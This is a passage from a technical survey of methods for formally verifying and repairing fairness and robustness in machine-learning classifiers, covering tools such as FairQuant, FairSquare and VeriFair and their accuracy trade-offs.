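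A percentage based on the number of cells can differ from one based on their volume in the feature space. In the loan model, ethnicity can change the decision in six of the 18 cells (33%), which make up 30% of the feature space by volume. The difference could be much larger in a real ensemble, where some cells are far narrower than others.

### Networks made of logic gates

Trees are easy to analyse because they reduce each number to a few yes-or-no answers. Logic-gate networks do this before the data reaches the model. Each "neuron" is a gate such as AND or XOR that takes two bits and returns one. The wiring is random and fixed, and training selects one of the 16 possible functions for each gate. The inputs must therefore be bits, so a numerical feature becomes a row of bits that show which cut-offs it has passed. With cut-offs at $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, an income of $50,000 becomes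 1, 1, 0.

A logic-gate network is already a logical formula, so it is well suited to Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers, with no real numbers to handle or ReLUs to relax. Each class has its own block of output bits, and the confidence is the winning block's share of all the ones. In a two-class network, if the winning class has 120 ones and the other has 30, the confidence is 0.8. Counting ones avoids the softmax approximation that limited the 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues to a few classes.

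*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on German Credit, Adult, Law School, COMPAS and a version of Adult with five income classes. For exact-match fairness, the SAT solver Kissat took less than ten seconds per query on one of the largest COMPAS networks, at every threshold tried. A binary search found the lowest safe threshold for nearly all the networks within eight hours. The exceptions were German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, most of which timed out. Adding gates to the output layer slowed the solver much more than adding them to earlier layers, probably because more output bits allow finer differences in confidence.

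The researchers also checked whether any input could reach each threshold. Some input always could in the fairness queries, but none could in the robustness queries on Adult with a tolerance of four or five buckets, so those robustness guarantees were vacuous. The researchers did not compare running times with the 2024 method because they could not reproduce its published figures. Queries reported to take less than a minute sometimes took several.

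Putting numbers into buckets does not weaken a proof of exact-match fairness. Two people with the same income always fall in the same bucket, so the proof covers every real income. The drawbacks are in accuracy and robustness. The networks used at most 20 buckets per feature, and only five for German Credit, and they cannot distinguish between people in the same bucket.

For robustness, suppose incomes from $0 to $100,000 fall into 20 equal buckets of $5,000. Two incomes a dollar apart can lie on opposite sides of a cut-off, and the network treats them like two incomes from the far ends of those buckets. A proof for a tolerance of one bucket therefore covers all pairs of incomes up to $5,000 apart, but if the proof fails, there is a violating pair in which every numerical feature is almost identical. Lowering the tolerance from $5,000 to $1 doesn't make the property easier to satisfy, whereas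 in a conventional network, where confidence changes gradually, a smaller tolerance usually allows a lower threshold. A smaller tolerance does narrow the strips beside the cut-offs where violations can occur, but to see that benefit, a developer would have to measure the share of violating inputs, as BoxQTE does for trees.

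## Group fairness and the share of inputs treated unfairly

A counterexample proves that a model can treat someone unfairly, but it does not show how often this happens. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives an extreme case. On a German Credit network with nine hidden neurons, Fairify found one counterexample in each of 194 of the 201 parts of the feature space. Those are 194 profiles out of more than 435 trillion, and the paper's tool, also called FairQuant, proved that the same network treats at least 58% of the feature space fairly.

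### Adding up the fair regions

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a fairness score as the share of inputs for which changing the protected attribute never changes the decision. The tool joins two copies of the network and uses Marabou to search a region for violations. If there are none, it adds the region's size to the score. Otherwise it cuts the region in half along an unprotected feature and checks both halves. Choosing this feature at random often worked about as well as more elaborate rules. On COMPAS networks with 50 to 250 neurons, DeepGemini certified an average of about 51% of the feature space in half an hour, compared with 27% for an older verifier, Libra.

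FairQuant replaces the solver with a faster calculation that bounds the network's output over a region. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a small hiring network:

output = 0.2·ReLU(2a + 0.5s + 1.2e) − ReLU(−0.2a + 0.7s + 0.4e)

Here a is an interview score from 1 to 5, e is years of experience from 0 to 5, and s is 0 for women and 1 for men. An output above zero means the applicant is hired. There are 30 profiles, each with a male and a female version.

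FairQuant bounds the network's output separately for women and men. Over the whole feature space, the output lies between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men. These bounds are too wide to show whether the network is fair, so the tool splits the range of the interview score, the feature that could change the output most. For scores of 4 and 5, both lower bounds are at least 1, so the network hires everyone and the region is fair. This region contains 12 profiles, or 40% of the total. Another split certifies the six profiles with a score of 3, which raises the certified share to 60%.

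Checking the other 12 profiles by hand shows that six are fair and six are violations, in which the network hires the woman and rejects the man. The true fair share is therefore 80%, and the 60% is a lower bound because it leaves out fair profiles in regions that the tool has not settled. FairQuant marks a whole region as unfair if one sex's bounds are all above zero and the other's are all below.

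To save time, FairQuant halves a region at most 20 times. After 15 halvings, it tests up to ten random profiles. If it finds a violation, it stops splitting and leaves the region undecided. The table shows its results for 32 networks.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Proved fair | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 84–96% | 0.4–71 seconds |
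| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult, sex | 12 | 10–200 | 19–91% | 0.9 seconds to 8 minutes |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97–98% | 0.01–101 seconds |

On the Adult networks, Fairify never certified more than 0.64% of the feature space in about half an hour. FairQuant also found violations in all 32 networks, including the one German Credit network where Fairify and PyCT had found none. FairQuant certified 99.8% of that network's feature space as fair. But a network that gives everyone the same answer would score 100%, so this percentage means little without the network's accuracy.

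Low scores are also hard to interpret. FairQuant did not prove any region entirely unfair for the first three datasets, so the true fair share of the lowest-scoring Adult network could be anywhere from 19% to just under 100%. A developer can't conclude that this network is less fair than one that scored 91%, because it may only have been harder to analyse. Zhao and colleagues criticise both tools for providing only lower bounds. Their own tool for tree ensembles, BoxQTE, also provides upper bounds.

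FairQuant bounds the output for each sex separately, so it can certify a region as fair only if everyone there gets the same decision. It leaves any region that the decision boundary crosses undecided, even if the network ignores sex. With continuous features, it can therefore never certify 100% of the inputs for a perfectly fair network that both hires and rejects people. DeepGemini's solver compares both copies of the network on the same profile, so it could prove such a network fair without splitting the input space.

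In all seven COMPAS networks, the unfair share equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625, which suggests that the feature space contains only 625 profiles. If so, running each network 1,250 times, twice for each profile, would have given the same answer, even for the largest, which has 10,000 neurons.

### Why a share of the space is not a share of people

Xie and colleagues suggest that banks could require a fairness score above 95% for credit decisions. But the score measures the share of the feature space without violations, which can differ from the share of applicants treated fairly. The lender's network from the section on protected attributes approves men with incomes above 0.5 and women with incomes above 0.7, so violations fill 20% of the feature space and the score is 80%. Sex decides the outcome for 60% of applicants if that many have incomes between 0.5 and 0.7, but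 for almost none if nearly all earn less than 0.5.

The lender could also raise the score without changing the network or improving anyone's treatment. Extending the permitted range of incomes from 0–1 to 0–10 reduces the violations to 2% of the space, so the network now passes at 98%.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages assume uniformly distributed features, and point out that the method could weight regions by population instead. The percentages would then be shares of people, but calculating them would require a model of how people are distributed over the feature space.

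### Comparing acceptance rates

Group fairness always needs such a description because it compares how often a model favours different groups. The most common version, demographic parity, uses a ratio:

P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group) ≥ γ

γ is often set to 0.8, following the 80% rule, a guideline on discrimination in American hiring. Another version, equal opportunity, compares only qualified people.

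The ratio can reveal discrimination that exact-match fairness misses. The lender who reads only the postcode passes the exact-match test, but approves 20% of group B and 90% of group A, a ratio of 0.22. An auditor could calculate this ratio from a list of past applicants, but the result would cover only those applicants. Ghosh, Basu and Meel write in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* that a group fairness verifier is meant to compute bias beyond a finite dataset, given a probability distribution of the features.

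### Probability as a volume

*Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) describes the population with a short program that generates random people. The verifier combines this program with the classifier and calculates how often the classifier outputs "yes" for each group. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents the full method and a tool, FairSquare.

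Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings, each scaled from 0 to 1, add up to more than 1. The population program draws savings uniformly between 0 and 1 for everyone. It draws income uniformly between 0 and 1 for group A, but between 0 and 0.6 for group B.

On a graph of income against savings, the approved members of group A fill a triangle. The distribution is uniform, so the triangle's area equals their share of the group. For other distributions, the verifier weights each part of the area by how many people it contains. Computing weighted volumes is hard for complicated shapes but easy for boxes, so FairSquare fills the shape with non-overlapping boxes.

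The box with income and savings both above 0.5 fits inside the triangle and contains 25% of group A, so the lender approves at least 25%. The lender refuses everyone in the box with both below 0.5, which contains another 25%, so it approves at most 75%. For group B, the box with income above 0.3 and savings above 0.7 contains 15% of the group, and the lender approves all of them. The lender refuses the 40% with savings below 0.4, and another 15% with income below 0.3 and savings between 0.4 and 0.7, so it approves at most 45%. Each further round adds smaller boxes in the gaps.

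| Round | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25–75% | 15–45% | 0.20–1.80 |
| 2 | 37.5–62.5% | 22.5–37.5% | 0.36–1.00 |
| 3 | 43.8–56.3% | 26.3–33.8% | 0.47–0.77 |

After three rounds the ratio cannot reach 0.8, so the program is unfair by this standard. The verifier doesn't need the exact rates, which are 50% and 30%.

FairSquare uses the SMT solver Z3 to find the boxes and steers it towards the regions that contain most people. The probability of a box is a product because the program's random draws are independent. Correlations come from later steps in the program. In one example by Albarghouthi and colleagues, the program moves minority applicants five places down a ranking of colleges, and a hiring rule then compares college rank with work experience. The rule never uses ethnicity, but it hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority.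 Giving experience five times the weight raises the ratio of minority to majority hiring rates to about 0.95.

The boxes also serve as a certificate. An outsider can check that each box lies inside the right region and add up their probabilities without trusting the tool.

Albarghouthi and colleagues tested 13 small classifiers, trained to predict high incomes, against three population models. A classifier counted as fair if its rate of high-income predictions for women was more than 0.85 times its rate for men. FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 combinations fair and 11 unfair, but could not settle the other seven within its 15-minute time limits. The neural networks had only one or two hidden neurons. For one network with two, FairSquare had narrowed the ratio only to between 0.03 and 675 after 15 minutes.

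### Sampling with a bounded chance of error

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) estimates the acceptance rates by sampling. Its tool, VeriFair, generates people with the population program, runs the classifier on them, and keeps sampling until the ratio of the rates is clearly above or below the required value.

Stopping at a convenient moment creates a statistical problem. The usual limits on sampling error apply to a sample size chosen in advance, and a tool that checks after every sample has many chances to stop on a misleading result. VeriFair therefore uses a wider limit that remains valid whenever it stops. With n samples from a group, the estimated rate is within

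√((0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9)·ln(24/δ)) / n)

of the true rate, except with probability δ. Suppose the lender in the previous example wants at most one chance in ten billion of a wrong verdict, divided equally between the two groups. With 10,000 samples from each, the error is at most 4.2 percentage points. If the observed rates are 50% and 30%, the ratio is at most 34.2/45.8, or 0.75, so VeriFair can declare the program unfair.

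At that error probability, VeriFair solved all 39 of FairSquare's problems, each in less than 200 seconds. When Bastani and colleagues ran FairSquare, it timed out on four problems and gave the same answers as VeriFair on the other 35. VeriFair doesn't analyse the classifier's structure, so its running time depends mostly on how long the classifier and population model take to run.

This allowed Bastani and colleagues to test a network that recognises sketches of dogs. Two other networks generated the sketches, one trained on drawings by Americans and the other on drawings by people elsewhere. Together the three networks had about 16 million parameters, compared with 37 in the largest network FairSquare had analysed. VeriFair took about ten minutes. The classifier recognised dogs in sketches from the non-American generator only about 59% as often as in those from the American one, below the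 required 85%. Some of this difference may be due to how well each generator draws.

Sampling becomes slow when the true ratio is close to the required one, because it must narrow its bounds on the ratio until the required value falls outside them. VeriFair took 84 hours to decide whether the same classifier met a 60% requirement, and had not reached a decision for 59% after 96 hours. FairSquare's box method slows down for the same reason.

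FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in principle because its bounds are certain, but sampling's one-in-ten-billion chance of error is negligible compared with the risk that the population program is wrong. Sampling can't prove that a violation never occurs, but group fairness only concerns rates, which sampling estimates well.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) also covers recurrent networks, the type used for the sketches. Xie and colleagues explain that the paper's method samples the network to learn a simpler probabilistic model of it, then analyses that model exactly.

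A population program can also express some causal assumptions. Bastani and colleagues checked whether sex affected predicted income other than through years of education, and three classifiers passed. Two of the three failed demographic parity under the same population model. This may be partly because the causal test limits a difference between rates instead of a ratio.

### Faster methods with certain bounds

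Measuring a probability exactly is harder than finding one violation. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. Their tool, PV, still takes less than a minute to solve some problems that FairSquare can't solve in 15 minutes.

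PV starts with limits of 0 and 1 on the probability of approval. It bounds the network's output over many boxes of inputs at once. If everyone in a box is approved, PV adds the box's probability to the lower limit, and if everyone is rejected, PV subtracts it from the upper limit. It then splits the remaining boxes, starting with the most probable. Unlike FairSquare, it doesn't need an SMT solver to find the boxes. Demographic parity requires limits on four probabilities, which PV refines in parallel until they are tight enough to determine whether the ratio meets the fairness requirement. On an ACAS Xu robustness problem, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

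The method is complete unless the true value lies exactly on the limit or the network's output is exactly zero for a measurable share of inputs. It does not account for rounding errors, although Boetius and colleagues say they could add this. A more serious limitation is how the method scales with the number of features. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), splitting the input space in this way has exponential complexity in high dimensions.

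*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead. Each split divides the population into people for whom a neuron is on and people for whom it is off. This gives tighter linear bounds on the output, which the tool converts into limits on the probability. To choose a neuron, it calculates the share of people for whom the current bounds leave that neuron's state uncertain. A neuron with a smaller share should itself leave less slack in the limits after the split. Wang and Tsiotras report that BaB-prob consistently outperforms earlier methods when there are many inputs, including on image classifiers. The probabilities are easy to compute if the inputs follow a normal distribution. Other distributions may require sampling, and then the limits are no longer certain.

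### Estimating global robustness

The same idea applies to robustness, which Zhao and colleagues measure as the share of confident inputs for which no small change alters the class. To estimate this share by sampling, a tool draws inputs at random and runs a local robustness verifier on each. If the verifier proves that all 1,000 sampled inputs are robust, the rule of three from the first section puts the non-robust share below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Any input on which the verifier times out must count as a possible failure.

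A test that needs less computation draws an input and one random neighbour and checks whether their classes agree, but it measures something much weaker and is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. The classifier with one input, x, that changes class at zero shows the difference. If x is uniform between −10 and 10 and ε is 1.5, some permitted change alters the class for 15% of inputs, but a randomly chosen change does so in only 3.75% of cases. The gap is usually much larger for images, because few random changes push an image towards the decision boundary.

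Wang and Tsiotras note that sampling works for any network, but that greater confidence requires more samples. As with group fairness, the result also depends on the distribution the samples are drawn from.

### Who should describe the population?

In the example with income and savings, the ratio happens to equal the upper limit on group B's incomes. That limit is 0.6, so the lender fails the 80% rule. With the same classifier and proof method, a population program that sets the limit at 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.9, and the lender passes.

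Albarghouthi and colleagues found this reversal with classifiers trained on the Adult data. One decision tree with four conditions passed when the population program drew every feature independently, but failed under both programs that included correlations. The tree does not use sex as an input. If the program also makes all other features independent of sex, the tree's inputs have the same distribution for men and women, so it must pass. A company could get a favourable verdict just by choosing this population model.

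This is a good reason not to let the company choose alone. In 2016, Albarghouthi and colleagues proposed that a government agency publish a population model, such as one based on census data, and that organisations making important decisions measure their fairness against it. That would make results comparable and prevent organisations from choosing convenient assumptions. But the people who apply to a particular lender may differ greatly from the general population, and a census doesn't record most of what a lender asks.

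Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model to data. A model fitted to the lender's own applicants better reflects the people the lender actually makes decisions about, but it leaves out people whom earlier discrimination discouraged from applying. It may also be least accurate for small groups, because they provide the fewest records.

Requiring the proof to hold for a range of plausible populations would be safer, because a verdict under one population model doesn't show how close a lender is to failing. The lender in the example passes whenever group B's upper income limit is at least 0.8, and a regulator can compare that condition with evidence about real incomes.

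Bastani and colleagues also point out that VeriFair can run on real applicants as they arrive, which removes the need for a population model. But an unfair classifier would stay in use until the evidence was strong enough. Even if the lender in the example accepted a 5% chance of a wrong verdict, the unfair program would decide the applications of about 2,100 people from each group before VeriFair reached a verdict.

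## Training and repairing models so that the proof succeeds

When a verifier finds a violation, the developer has to produce a model without one by changing the training loss, the architecture, or the weights of the trained model. Networks with orthogonal layers are the main example of changing the architecture. The methods below mostly change the loss or the weights, and some give much weaker guarantees than their titles suggest.

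### Why ordinary training fails the check

A lender's model might approve anyone whose score wn + vs − c is positive, where n is income and s is −1 for women and 1 for men. Sex has no effect if v is zero, but if v is 0.001, sex decides the outcome for everyone whose score without the sex term lies within 0.001 of zero. Ordinary training moves v away from zero whenever sex helps to predict the labels, and nothing in the loss brings it back to exactly zero. The remaining violations may fall in a range of scores so narrow that it contains no training records, so training doesn't penalize them.

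Training also makes networks harder to analyse. *Correct-By-Construction* tests an untrained and a trained network for the Adult census data with Fairify, the verifier that divides the feature space into parts. Fairify proved the untrained network fair in all 16,000 parts in 38 minutes. For the trained network, which had an accuracy of 84.85%, it spent almost three hours on 21 parts, found violations in 15 and could not decide the other six.

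### Penalising unfairness in the loss

Khedr and Shoukry add a fairness penalty to the usual loss:

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty

Researchers have tried adding two penalties to training. The local penalty is based on the worst prediction the network could make for anyone who counts as similar to the person in each training record. The global penalty is an upper limit on how far the outputs for two similar people can differ anywhere in the feature space. Bound propagation computes both, so training can reduce them by gradient descent.

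To make the limit in the global penalty easy to compute, the published derivation drops the requirement that the two people be similar, so the limit covers the gap between any two people's outputs. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network is fair if this limit reaches zero, but such a network would also give everybody the same output. In practice they stop well short of zero, and the guarantee comes from running their verifier on the trained network.

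On German Credit, with a tolerance for numerical features, a stronger penalty λ let the proof succeed on more parts of the feature space but lowered accuracy. At λ = 0.0001, the proof succeeded on 8.64% of the parts and accuracy was 74.33%. At λ = 0.01, the figures were 95.06% and 73.00%. At λ = 0.05, the proof succeeded on every part, but accuracy fell to 66.33%, which is worse than calling everyone a good risk.

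Khedr and Shoukry also report how often each network answers "yes", because a network can become fair by giving nearly every input the same answer. On Law School, again with a tolerance, the global penalty cut the share of "yes" answers from 21.51% to 9.10% and accuracy from 87.60% to 79.92%. With that penalty, 51.87% of the parts passed, compared with 78.54% with the local penalty. On Adult, the global penalty had the higher pass rate, at 100% compared with 61.92%.

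Benussi and colleagues use a solver inside the training loop. For each training record x, it finds the similar person x* whose output differs most from the output for x. The loss is then

λ × prediction loss + (1 − λ) × |f(x) − f(x*)|

They train on predictions alone for the first half of the run, then give the two terms equal weight for the second half. The solver looks for the worst-case similar person, which a gradient-based attack may miss, but it searches only around training records. A separate run of their verifier then bounds the change over the whole input space.

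Those certified limits are far lower than the limits for networks trained by other methods. On Adult, the output of a network with 100 hidden neurons never changes by more than 0.00072 between similar people, compared with 0.042 for a network trained with SenSR, a gradient-based method. Training the 100-neuron network took nine hours, and even a network with eight hidden neurons took two hours, compared with 21 seconds for ordinary training without the protected attributes.

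With a limit that low, the networks can still separate people by category but make almost no use of their continuous features. This follows from the argument about chains of small steps. The networks were trained for people within a distance of 0.2 of each other. If two people have the same categories and are at a distance of 2, ten steps connect them, so their outputs can differ by at most 0.0072. Large differences in age or working hours could then raise a probability of 0.500 to at most 0.507.

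### Starting fair and staying fair

The method in *Correct-By-Construction* starts with a fair network and tries to keep it fair through every training update. It sets each initial weight at random to a tiny positive or negative number, such as e^(−10) (about 0.000045), because a network with all its weights at zero would be fair but could hardly learn. Fairify then checks that the starting network is fair. All six starting networks passed, taking between two and 38 minutes each, and were easy to prove fair because they had not yet learned anything.

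During training, the method sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a different value chosen at random. Survey researchers call this randomised response and use it to protect people who answer sensitive questions. With k possible values, the true one survives with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

The method chooses γ so that the attribute's effects on certain weight updates cancel on average.

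In the lender's model, v starts at zero, and each record changes it in proportion to the prediction error times s. These changes cancel on average only if γ = 0, when a coin flip decides which sex the network sees, and even then they don't cancel exactly in any one batch. With the paper's learning rate of 0.01, batches of 64 records and initial errors of about 0.5, a single update typically moves v by about 0.0006. The model is then unfair to anyone whose score is within 0.0006 of zero.

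The theorem therefore shows only that the updated network is "expected" to be fair, and its proof assumes that the network is linear over a small update and that the random variation vanishes. A further bound shows that large deviations become less likely as the sample grows, but it doesn't rule them out. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair and needs no verification afterwards. Fairify checked only the starting networks. The trained networks were evaluated on a test set, where changing the protected attribute changed no decisions, but a network with violations in a narrow region of inputs could pass the same test.

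On Law School, switching the recorded gender changed an ordinary network's decision for 74% of the test records. The new method reduced this to zero, and accuracy went from 84.41% to 84.40%. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 72.53% to 67.75%. Training took only about 2% longer. Running Fairify again on the trained network would show whether the guarantee holds, although it might well time out.

### Turning counterexamples into constraints

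Chen and colleagues, who train the security classifiers described earlier, do verify the finished model. Each classifier is a set of logic rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. One classifier detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Its inputs include whether a page uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and how many background processes, or web workers, the page starts. One rule adds −1.99 to the score if the page uses no WebAssembly and starts at most one worker.

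The developer wants more workers never to make a page look less suspicious. Training alternates between two steps:

1. A verifier searches all possible inputs for a violation. In the example, it finds that a WebAssembly page with one worker gets a higher score than one with three.
2. The scores of those two pages are sums of rule values, here R₁ and R₂. The program adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ and trains for another pass through the data while enforcing it.

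The program temporarily replaces the rules' sharp conditions with smooth ones so that it can use gradient descent, then restores the sharp ones before the next check. The loop ends only when the verifier finds no counterexample, so the guarantee covers every input and does not depend on how training went. A separate step adds new rules when the classifier needs more capacity.

The same loop handles different kinds of requirements. One is that gaining followers should never raise a Twitter account's spam score, because followers are expensive to buy. Another limits how much the score can change when an attacker replaces the value of a feature that is cheap to manipulate. Chen and colleagues trained a spam-account classifier with five such properties at once. Its true positive rate, the share of spam accounts it catches, was 5.4% lower than that of an ordinary tree ensemble, and its false positive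 rate was 0.1% higher.

The weakness is time, since every round needs a complete verification, and a new constraint can create violations elsewhere.

### Finding and flattening the steep regions

Retraining may be impossible if the model came from another company or the data are private. *REGLO*, a repair method published by Fu, Wang and colleagues in 2024, changes only the last layer's weights. It enforces bounded change, where ε here is the largest permitted change in the output.

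A violation requires a steep slope. If the outputs for two inputs a distance d apart differ by more than ε, the slope must exceed ε/d somewhere between them. The search can therefore look for single points where the slope is steep instead of pairs of inputs. Such a point doesn't prove a violation, because the steep stretch may be too short for the output to change by more than ε. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each linear region, the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, so a mixed-integer solver can look for the steepest region, exclude it and look for the next.

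The two-neuron network used throughout, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), can be repaired by reducing its output weights. Suppose the output may change by at most 0.15 when each input changes by up to 0.1, which limits the slope to 1.5. In both of the network's linear regions, the output rises by 2 when both inputs rise by 1, so both regions exceed this limit. The smallest sufficient repair reduces each output weight from 1 to 0.75, which scales the output to three-quarters of its original value and keeps the change within 0.15.

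Changing only the last layer leaves the borders between the linear regions where they were and makes finding the smallest change a convex problem, which a solver can solve reliably. But the change affects every input that uses those weights. For example, it lowers the output for an applicant at (0.5, 0.5) from 1 to 0.75, so a lender that approves outputs above 0.8 would now reject that applicant.

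Fu and colleagues prove a limit on such side effects. Outside the repaired regions, the permitted change of ε grows to at most

ε + 2L × (size of the weight change) × (size of the largest input)

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers. With an ordinary network's L, this can be far too large to be useful. The full method therefore searches again after each repair and continues until no steep region remains. They also prove that a repair always exists. It does, because setting the last layer to zero removes every violation by giving everyone the same output.

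The experiments on German Credit stop much earlier. They use random sampling to find steep points and repair the areas around 30 of them. The goal was for age to change the output by no more than 0.01. The repair cut the certified limit from 12.5 to 0.29 and lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6%. However, an attack found a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by 0.028, so the repaired network violates the property.

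Bounded change can also improve without changing any decision. The earlier network approves a loan when ReLU(n − 0.2s − 0.5) is above zero, with s = 1 for women. Switching sex changes its output by up to 0.2. Multiplying the output weight by 0.05 reduces this to 0.01, but the network still approves and refuses the same people. Fu and colleagues report how far outputs move but not how many decisions still depend on age, so their results don't rule this out.

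On the security datasets, REGLO met its robustness targets in seconds or minutes. For detecting pages that mine cryptocurrency, it took three seconds, while the counterexample loop took more than two hours and reached almost the same accuracy. For detecting Twitter spam accounts, the loop had not finished after 24 hours. REGLO's network was slightly more accurate than the loop's unfinished classifier (93.08% against 92.20%), but it flagged 9.19% of honest accounts as spam, compared with 2.3% for the loop's.

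### A repair that covers a hundred people

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, May 2026) presents a fairness repair that works directly on decisions. It starts from 100 training records and guarantees that the person in each record gets the same class as everyone who differs from them only in the protected attribute.

The repair has two stages. Gradient descent first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar values in the last hidden layer, while a few hundred training records help to preserve accuracy. A mixed-integer solver then finds the smallest change to the output layer that puts each group of similar people entirely on one side of the decision boundary. One zero-or-one variable per record sets the side, so the number of these variables depends on the number of records, not the size of the network. The whole repair takes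 18 seconds on average.

Tight bounds prevent unnecessary changes in the second stage. In the paper's small example, two hidden neurons can each reach 14, but never for the same input. A repair that uses a separate range for each neuron must allow for both reaching 14 at once, so it has to change both output weights by about 0.064. Tracking how the neurons depend on the inputs reduces this change to about 0.049.

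The guarantee is local, although the paper refers to the entire input space. When the attribute is sex, with two recorded values, the guarantee covers 200 inputs, and running the repaired network on each of them would prove the same thing. A formal proof adds more when the definition of similarity also lets a numerical feature vary.

Outside the 100 groups, the evidence comes from sampling. Ma and colleagues repaired networks for nine combinations of dataset and attribute. On average, the share of inputs whose predicted class depended on the attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43% in the full datasets, and from 4.79% to 0.33% among 100,000 random inputs. The three other repair methods they compared did worse. But tools that search for discrimination still found violations in most of the repaired networks. For race on the Adult dataset, one tool found 74% as many violations as before the repair.

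### Does fairness cost little accuracy?

The papers generally describe the loss of accuracy as small. For comparison, the table includes the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the more common answer, since such a classifier is perfectly fair and robust. The figures for Adult and German Credit follow from the class shares that Benussi and colleagues report. The figure for COMPAS is the accuracy of the untrained network in *Correct-By-Construction*, which should be close to that of a constant answer.

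| Method | Dataset and attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Constant answer | Guarantee for the final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khedr and Shoukry, global penalty | Adult, exact match | 84.55% | 82.33% | 76% | Proved for 97.86% of parts |
| Khedr and Shoukry, global penalty | German Credit, exact match | 75.30% | 72.66% | 70% | Proved for 92.59% of parts |
| *Correct-By-Construction* | Adult, sex | 83.30% | 83.23% | 76% | Fair "in expectation" |
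| *Correct-By-Construction* | COMPAS, race | 72.53% | 67.75% | About 56% | Fair "in expectation" |
| Fu and colleagues | German Credit, age | 76.6% | 75.6% | 70% | Output changes by at most 0.29 |
| Fu and colleagues | German Credit, age, repaired for ages 25–54 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 70% | Output changes by at most 0.039 |
| Ma and colleagues | Adult, sex | 85.24% | 82.50% | 76% | Proved around 100 records |
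| Ma and colleagues | COMPAS, age | 73.85% | 70.28% | About 56% | Proved around 100 records |
| Ma and colleagues | German Credit, sex | 72.67% | 69.67% | 70% | Proved around 100 records |

On Adult, the ordinary networks beat the constant answer by about seven to nine points, so a loss of 2.2 points removes about a quarter of that advantage. Most of the other losses on Adult and COMPAS remove between a fifth and a third. These losses may be acceptable, but they are larger than they look in raw percentages.

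On German Credit the claim fails in two of the four rows, where the fairer network is no more accurate than calling everyone a good risk. After the repair by Ma and colleagues, neither random sampling nor any of four search tools found a violation on this dataset, but a network that gave every applicant the same answer would produce the same result. The test set has only 300 records, so the drop from 72.67% to 69.67% amounts to nine people, and small differences between methods mean very little.

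A more demanding baseline is a network that never receives the protected attribute and therefore satisfies exact-match fairness. A developer can also get this guarantee from a trained network by entering the same attribute value for everyone. In the lender's network above, entering s = 0 for all applicants gives men and women the same income threshold of 0.5.

Only Benussi and colleagues include a network trained without the protected attribute among their baselines, and it clearly beat both fairness-trained networks in ordinary accuracy. The other fairness results in the table compare a fairer network with one that uses the attribute, so they show how much accuracy a method loses relative to an unfair network, but not whether it is better than deleting the attribute. For exact-match fairness, a developer should try deleting the attribute first.

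Training can help when deleting a feature isn't enough. Benussi and colleagues used a learned metric that also discounts features that reveal the protected attribute. Under this metric, the networks without that attribute had the worst certified limits of all. Their training method lowered the limit by an average factor of more than 78,000 for networks with two hidden layers. Similarly, the training loop of Chen and colleagues lets a security classifier use easily faked features while limiting how much an attacker gains by faking them.

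## Inputs that never occur and guarantees that cover nothing

A property that holds "for every input" covers only the inputs in the chosen feature space that meet the property's conditions. If the space includes inputs that could never occur, a violation may affect nobody. Conditions that are too strict may exclude every input, in which case a correct proof guarantees nothing.

### Impossible people and images of noise

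Most verifiers start from a box in which each feature varies independently. Suppose a lender's box allows ages from 18 to 68 and work experience from 0 to 50 years. If nobody starts work before 18, half of this box describes people who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. The problem is far worse for images, because nearly all combinations of pixel values look like television static.

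Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that VHAGaR's analysis includes meaningless inputs. They write that it could in theory consider only meaningful ones, but that this would require a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. They therefore use the set of all images as an over-approximation.

A proof that no image above a certain margin can change class also applies to real photographs. But a counterexample may be an image that never occurs in practice. VHAGaR's upper bound on the smallest safe margin therefore still holds for real digits, while its lower bound may come from an image of noise, so the true threshold for real digits could be much lower.

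A model can still receive impossible inputs. A clerk may type 30 years of experience instead of 3, a sensor may fail, and an attacker can submit anything the program accepts. The full box is therefore usually the right choice for security. For fairness, a violation that affects only people who could not exist may harm no one, and repairing it could reduce the model's accuracy without benefiting anyone.

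### Constraints between features

The developer can add the missing rule to the solver's query. In a query about pairs, it has to apply to both inputs:

experience ≤ age − 18 and experience′ ≤ age′ − 18

These constraints are linear, so SMT and mixed-integer solvers can handle them directly. Methods that bound the output over boxes can discard a box if every point in it violates a constraint, but to stay sound they must keep any box where only some points do.

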